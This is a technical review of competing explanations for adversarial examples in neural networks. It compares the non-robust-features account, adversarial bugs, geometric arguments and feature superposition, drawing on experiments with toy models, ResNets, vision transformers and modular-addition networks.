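Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the class well but are easy for an attacker to change. They treat a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

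$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst perturbation δ within the attacker's limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the correct label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong one. Suppose a faint texture has a strength of 0.02 in every photograph of a cat and −0.02 in every photograph of a dog. The texture identifies the animal perfectly, but an attacker who can change its strength by 0.03 can reverse its sign. Ordinary training rewards a network for using the texture because the training images never include the reversed version.

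To test whether perturbations contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a target class, then changed its label to that class. To a person, the result looks like a collection of wrongly labelled pictures, such as cats labelled "deer". They trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels:

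| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class fixed by the original one and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, despite its lower accuracy. If every cat is labeled "deer", a network that learns from the visible animal will call real cats deer and score close to zero. It can reach 43.7% only by learning from the perturbations. When the targets are random, some visible traces of the target class could leak into the images, and Gabriel Goh found that such traces do give a little accuracy.

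This account also explains why perturbations transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) accepts that the account explains why adversarial examples exist and transfer, but re-examines it under other training methods, where a pattern that helps a network learn from labels may be of little use.

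### Adversarial examples that teach a network nothing

Not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran built some that do not transfer between networks, and a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs and try to find out how common they are.

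Their measure uses four more networks with the same architecture and training as the attacked one but different random starting weights. They average the four outputs and compare the result for the clean image *x* and the attacked image *x′*:

$$JS_{\Delta}=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,y'}}$$

Here *f̃* is the average output, *JS* is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities, and ρ<sub>y,y′</sub> is the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the other networks' outputs differ as much as they do between a real cat and a real deer. A value near 0 means that the perturbation works only on the network it was made for.

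When the perturbation limit was very small, a sizeable share of successful attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 exploited bugs specific to that network. Above a certain limit, most attacks changed patterns that other networks also used. Adversarially trained networks resisted attacks that exploited bugs well, and perturbations had to reach about 32/255 to change the shared patterns enough to fool them.

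Bugs are also easily disrupted by ordinary image changes. Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in the network's training to images from successful targeted attacks. The network still assigned the attacker's class to 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples, but to only 3.9% of examples designed not to transfer. It classified 85.7% of the latter correctly again.

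Crawford and colleagues also repeated another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which an ordinary network is trained on images altered to contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. Ilyas and colleagues found that this produces a fairly robust network without adversarial training. In the repetition, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the altered images. If so, the experiment cannot establish how robust a network would be if it were trained on images without those features.

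### Distance, variance and unfinished training

One geometric argument requires no assumptions about features. On a sphere in many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region of reasonable size. Suppose images were spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and a classifier misclassified 1% of them, all within one round cap. A typical image would then be only about 0.04 (2.3/√3,072) from a misclassified one. Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied such spheres in 2018.

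Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on clean images than standard networks do. They should make fewer if the distance from an image to the nearest error depended mainly on how many errors there are, because their errors are farther away. The argument for that dependence also assumes that images are spread more evenly than real images are.

Ilyas and colleagues analyzed a different geometric example, in which the images of two classes form bell-shaped clouds around opposite averages. When the directions vary independently, the best classifier gives each one a weight of μ/σ², where μ is the class average in that direction and σ² is the variance. If one direction has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, their weights are 1 and 40. An image at the class average then scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. A perturbation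 of length 0.125 can reduce this score to zero by moving the image almost entirely along the second direction.

They show that adversarial training keeps the same averages but acts as if each variance were larger:

$$\sigma_r^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where λ depends on the attacker's limit. If λ is 10, the two weights become about 0.84 and 0.85. The attacker now needs a perturbation of length 0.77, six times as long, but accuracy on clean images falls from 98.7% to 86.4%. The example thus reproduces both the vulnerability and the cost of removing it.

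*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It assumes that images vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along the rest, and that the classes overlap along the high-variance directions. Under these assumptions, a robust classifier needs the low-variance directions, but gradient descent learns them slowly. In a linear model with squared error and a step size of 0.5, the error along a direction with a variance of 1 halves at every step, while 95% of the error along a direction with a variance of 0.0001 remains after 1,000 steps.

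On this view, networks are fragile because they learn faint features too little, whereas in the two-cloud example they are fragile because they rely on faint features too much. Training the same network with an optimiser that learns all directions at similar speeds would help decide between these two explanations. If the network was learning faint features too little, this should make it more robust.

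Differences in the geometry could also explain why adversarial training works better on some models. In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) argue that training on adversarial examples outside the usual range of the data improves robustness, while training on examples within it improves accuracy on new data. They found that activations in the early layers of vision models and of text-generating language models vary along relatively few directions, which favours examples outside the usual range.

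### How overlapping features interfere

Suppose a layer represents each feature *i* by a direction *v*<sub>i</sub> of length 1, and that its activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength *a*<sub>i</sub>. A later layer can read feature *j* by projecting the activations onto its direction:

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

If all the feature directions are at right angles, other features add nothing to the reading of the target feature, so it is exact. If a layer has more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles, and other features interfere with the reading. The interference is usually small because few features are active in any one image. For example, if three other features are active at strength 1 and each overlaps the target by 0.1, they add 0.3 to the reading, which a negative constant added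 before a ReLU can cancel.

An attacker can activate far more features at once. If 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.05, the target's reading rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. The L2 norm of the change is √(100 × 0.05²), also 0.5, so the target rises as much as if the attacker had used a change of the same size to raise it directly, though nothing in the image supports the target itself. After subtracting 0.3, the ReLU still outputs 0.2.

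Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that an attacker can make this effect arbitrarily large within the perturbation budget. With a fixed L2 budget ε, however, spreading it over *k* features raises each by only ε/√*k*. If each overlaps the target by *c*, the total effect is

$$k\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot c=\epsilon\, c\,\sqrt{k}$$

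Quadrupling the number of features doubles the effect. Under an L-infinity limit on the features, the effect instead grows in proportion to the number of features, *k*. If each feature can change by at most 0.05, raising the target directly adds 0.05 to it, while raising the 100 other features adds 0.5. Real attackers are limited in how much they can change the pixels, so the earlier layers also determine how large a pixel change is needed to activate each feature.

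If *n* features share *m* dimensions as evenly as possible, the squares of one feature's overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself, add up to *n*/*m*. In this linear picture, the best L2 attack can shift a reading by ε√(*n*/*m*), compared with ε without superposition. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the shift is about 2.2ε.

### Toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first linked this interference to adversarial examples. In small networks, vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

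Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments. Their networks compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and try to reconstruct them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

They controlled superposition through the data. When each feature is usually zero, features rarely interfere, so the network can afford to pack in more of them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, from one where every feature is always present to one where each is present 10% of the time. The number of features per dimension is the sum of the squared weights in *W* divided by the number of hidden units. (The paper prints the number of input features in the denominator, apparently by mistake.)

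Gorton and Lewis then perturbed each input by up to 10% of the average input length, using random noise followed by one gradient step. Reconstruction became more vulnerable as superposition increased. The one clear exception was a dip in vulnerability when features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. They don't explain the dip. The ReLU may be responsible, since an active feature pushes its partner's reading far below zero, where a small perturbation has no effect. Each feature also has only one other that interferes with it.

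Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given level of sparsity. In the pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis compare in detail, the average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network. The robust networks also resisted attacks better than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the overlaps between features must matter as well as their number.

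These experiments vary superposition by changing how often features appear, but this also changes the inputs being attacked. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should, if anything, make the sparse networks look more robust. The networks also reconstruct numbers instead of choosing a class, so a larger reconstruction error does not correspond directly to a wrong answer.

### Superposition in robust ResNets

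Nobody knows the true features of a network trained on photographs, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure. For four ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 perturbation limits of 1, 3 and 5, they trained autoencoders to reconstruct each layer's activations using only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. Reconstruction error decreased as the networks' robustness increased.

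They infer that robust networks have less superposition and say they know of no other change that could lower the autoencoder's error. But adversarial training could plausibly lower it simply by making a network ignore many features. Suppose one network's activations vary along 400 of its 512 dimensions and another's along 50, with every feature in each network at right angles to the rest. Neither network has any superposition, but an autoencoder limited to eight features at a time will probably reconstruct the second network's activations more accurately.

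Gorton and Lewis also describe the four stages of ResNet-18 as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels wide, but those are the widths of ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. Either the widths or the name of the network must be wrong, which matters for a theory about how many features share each dimension.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the active autoencoder features per input for clean images, for a one-step gradient attack and for PGD, with 100,000 images in each condition:

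| Layer | Clean | One step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD nearly triples the number of active features in the last stage, as one would expect if it works by activating many interfering features. Bai and colleagues also found that attacks spread activity over more channels in the last layer, which fits this explanation. The one-step attack barely changes the number of active features in the last stage. If it still fooled the network on many images, those errors did not require many extra features, but Gorton and Lewis do not report how often either attack succeeded.

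The increase could also come from the autoencoder. Its dictionary was trained on clean activations, so it may take many features to describe activations unlike those in its training data. Counting features for random perturbations that change the last stage's activations by the same amount would test whether the increase is specific to attacks.

### Does adversarial training always reduce superposition?

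If superposition causes vulnerability, a network should become less superposed as it becomes robust. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on more networks and found changes in both directions. They also use a sparse autoencoder, but they measure how evenly the activity spreads over its features. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is feature *i*'s share of the total activity, the number of effective features is

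$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Two features with equal shares of the activity count as 2, but if one has 90% of it, they count as about 1.4. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. Values above 1 mean that features must share dimensions. In toy models with known features, the measure correlated with the reference values at 0.94.

Bereska and colleagues trained networks of different widths on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, with increasingly strong attacks during training. On tasks with only two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, up to twice the original. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%. Networks with a single layer of eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost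 features and the later ones gained many.

They conclude that these results contradict the simple claim that superposition causes vulnerability. This contradiction is weaker if the layers started with fewer effective features than neurons. A layer that goes from 0.3 to 0.6 effective features per neuron has twice as many features but still no superposition by their own definition. The main comparisons give changes relative to the original count, which don't show whether a layer is in superposition. The measure also doesn't account for how the features overlap, which seemed to matter in Gorton and Lewis's toy models.

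The two sets of ResNet results may be compatible. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so by Bereska and colleagues' rule, adversarial training should reduce features more there than on CIFAR-10. Applying both measures to the same networks would test this.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a classification task in which they could compute the correct answer after every perturbation. Each input contains several numbers that count as evidence for each class, and the class with the largest total is correct. The network must pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

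With four classes in two dimensions, for instance, the class directions could point right, up, left and down. The logit for "right" is its evidence minus the evidence for "left", and the logit for "up" is its evidence minus the evidence for "down". Suppose the evidence is 1 for "right", 0.9 for "up" and 0 for the others, so the network correctly outputs "right". If an attacker raises the evidence for "left" to 0.2 without changing the evidence for "right" or "up", the logit for "right" falls to 0.8. The logit for "up" is still 0.9, so the network outputs "up" even though "right" has the most evidence.

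Overlap lets an attacker cause such errors only if a feature interferes with two classes unequally. With three classes in two dimensions, for example, the directions can be 120 degrees apart, so that every pair overlaps by −0.5. Each logit is then 1.5 times the class's own evidence minus half the total evidence. The subtracted amount is the same for every class, so the class with the most evidence always has the largest logit.

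This is also what Stevinson and colleagues' formula implies. To move a linear network from class *j* to class *k*, the best perturbation under an L2 limit is

$$\delta\;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where *W*<sub>e</sub> is the matrix that compresses the input and *w*<sub>k</sub> is the direction from which the network reads class *k*. Each input changes in proportion to the difference between its overlaps with the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random perturbations scored about 0.

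We can learn little about superposition from the close match, however. The formula gives the gradient of the margin for any linear network, whether or not its features overlap. PGD follows gradients, so it should find this direction.

In one control, every class had its own direction at right angles to the others, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Such a network computes the correct totals, so its answer changes only when the correct answer does. Stevinson and colleagues then kept the number of dimensions at two and increased the number of classes. With a perturbation limit of 0.1 and independent inputs, robust accuracy fell from 100% for two classes to 88.1% for four, 75.4% for six and 56.3% for eight. They also kept one class at right angles to the rest, and attacks between two other classes did not change that class's inputs.

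### Why perturbations transfer

The formula also gives a condition for transfer. Suppose a second network has the same directions as the first, all rotated by a matrix *Q*. Rotation preserves overlaps, so *Q*<sup>⊤</sup>*Q* is the identity matrix and

$$(QW_e)^{\top}Q(w_k-w_j)=W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

The best perturbation is the same for both networks, even though their individual activations look different.

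Stevinson and colleagues changed the correlations in the data to control how similarly networks arranged their classes. With independent inputs, networks that started from different random weights arranged their classes differently. With 30 classes in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.17. When all the inputs were correlated, it rose to 0.88. As the arrangements became more alike, the share of perturbations that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98%.

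Similar geometry probably explains only part of the transfer, because correlated inputs also made the networks easier to fool. With six classes and a perturbation limit of 0.1, robust accuracy was 45.6% for fully correlated inputs and 75.4% for independent ones. Almost any perturbation transfers more easily to a network with small margins. Comparing networks with equal robust accuracy but different geometries would separate the two effects.

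### From toy tasks to image classifiers

For more realistic tests, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They added a narrow layer before the logits, with the number of dimensions ranging from a fifth of the number of classes to the full number. They report that successful attacks had the structure expected from the class directions. They also tested a network without the added layer, where weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions in use.

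But the added superposition explains little of these networks' vulnerability. In the published version of the paper, the vision transformers' robust accuracy barely changes with the width of the narrow layer. The effect was larger in an earlier version, which added the layer to a finished transformer for CIFAR-10. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps, a network with two dimensions kept 61.7% of its clean accuracy and one with ten dimensions kept 81.8%. At 0.05, the figures were 4.9% and 10.5%. The ten-dimensional network therefore failed on most images at the higher limit, even though ten classes fit in ten dimensions without superposition.

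An ordinary ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10 has 512 channels before the logits and only ten classes, so its class directions don't need to overlap. Attackers can still fool it on nearly every image. If superposition explains this vulnerability, the overlap must involve other features, probably in earlier layers.

One of the earlier experiments by Stevinson and colleagues could help test this. It started from a transformer trained on 14 million additional images, which reached almost 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The transformer's class directions were about equally far apart, so they should interfere about equally, like the three directions at 120 degrees. Stevinson and colleagues do not say how robust it was. If it was easy to fool, unequal overlaps between its class directions could not be the main reason.

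Researchers inserted sparse autoencoders into an ImageNet transformer, one layer at a time, to study its features. With an autoencoder in layer 2, 5 or 8, accuracy on attacked images rose only from 0% to 1% or 2%, so the reconstructed activations still contained most of what caused the errors. With one in layer 11, it rose to 11%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 100% to 86%. These results make it less likely that autoencoders miss the effect of an attack altogether, but they don't show that every extra active feature belongs to the network.

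### A network that adds numbers

Superposition is not necessary for adversarial examples. The earlier version of Stevinson and colleagues' paper shows this with a network trained to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. Researchers have worked out the algorithm that such networks learn. The network represents each number *a* by the positions of several clock hands, each turning at its own speed. Hand *k* stands at an angle of 2π*ka*/113, and the network stores the angle's sine and cosine. It then uses the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum to add the angles. The logit for a possible answer *c* is roughly

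$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Every term equals 1 when *c* is the correct answer. For other values of *c*, the terms partly cancel.

The network used about seven speeds, which require 14 sines and cosines for each number. Its layer has 100 dimensions per number, and the features were at right angles, but small perturbations still changed the answer. For 0 + 0, PGD needed a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.17. A pattern of waves built from the network's speeds, without gradients, needed 0.22, while random noise needed 2.04. None of the attacks transferred to networks that had learned different speeds.

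*Attacking the Representation Manifold*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studies the same task in more detail. It divides each perturbation into a part that turns the hands and a part that changes their length. As predicted, successful PGD attacks concentrated on the speeds the network uses, and attacks limited to those speeds worked about as well as PGD. How often a perturbation transferred depended on how many speeds the two networks shared.

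Adversarial training made these networks use hands that turn at a wider range of speeds, so an attacker has to disturb more hands to change the answer. Here, as in Bereska and colleagues' wide networks on simple tasks, robustness comes from adding features, but the extra features take up capacity.

The results may hold for more than one network design, since *On The Geometry and Topology of Representations* found that networks with fixed and with trainable attention learn the same algorithm for this task. But the attacks use inputs that never occur in practice, because a perturbed input contains a little of many of the 113 numbers instead of selecting exactly one.

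### Which observations tell the accounts apart?

The result of the relabelling experiment is consistent with both non-robust features and superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that perturbations consist of many useful features that happen to interfere with the target, so a new network could learn something from them too. This would require the new network to arrange its features in a similar way, so repeating the experiment on data that lead to different arrangements would test their explanation.

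Transfer distinguishes the two accounts more clearly when networks learn from the same data but arrange their features differently. In Stevinson and colleagues' task with independent inputs, the networks were more than 95% accurate, yet perturbations often failed to transfer. The evidence for "left" is unrelated to whether the answer is "right" or "up", so an attack that uses it exploits how one network stores the evidence rather than a pattern that predicts the class. Modular addition is less decisive because networks with different speeds have learned different features, so both accounts predict little transfer.

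This also complicates Crawford and colleagues' measure, which takes a perturbation's effect on other networks as a sign of shared patterns in the data. Networks with similar overlaps can also share interference. Researchers could separate these cases by running the relabelling experiment only on images whose perturbations transfer. If the perturbations work through interference between unrelated features, training on those images should teach a differently arranged network little about the target class.

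Counting a network's features after adversarial training does not clearly distinguish the superposition account from the non-robust features account. The superposition account predicts fewer features, but a network that abandons non-robust features would also have fewer. An increase is harder for both accounts to explain, unless the network had unused dimensions or learned new robust features. The most direct test would change the amount of superposition in an image classifier while keeping its data, accuracy and size the same, but Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do this in real networks.
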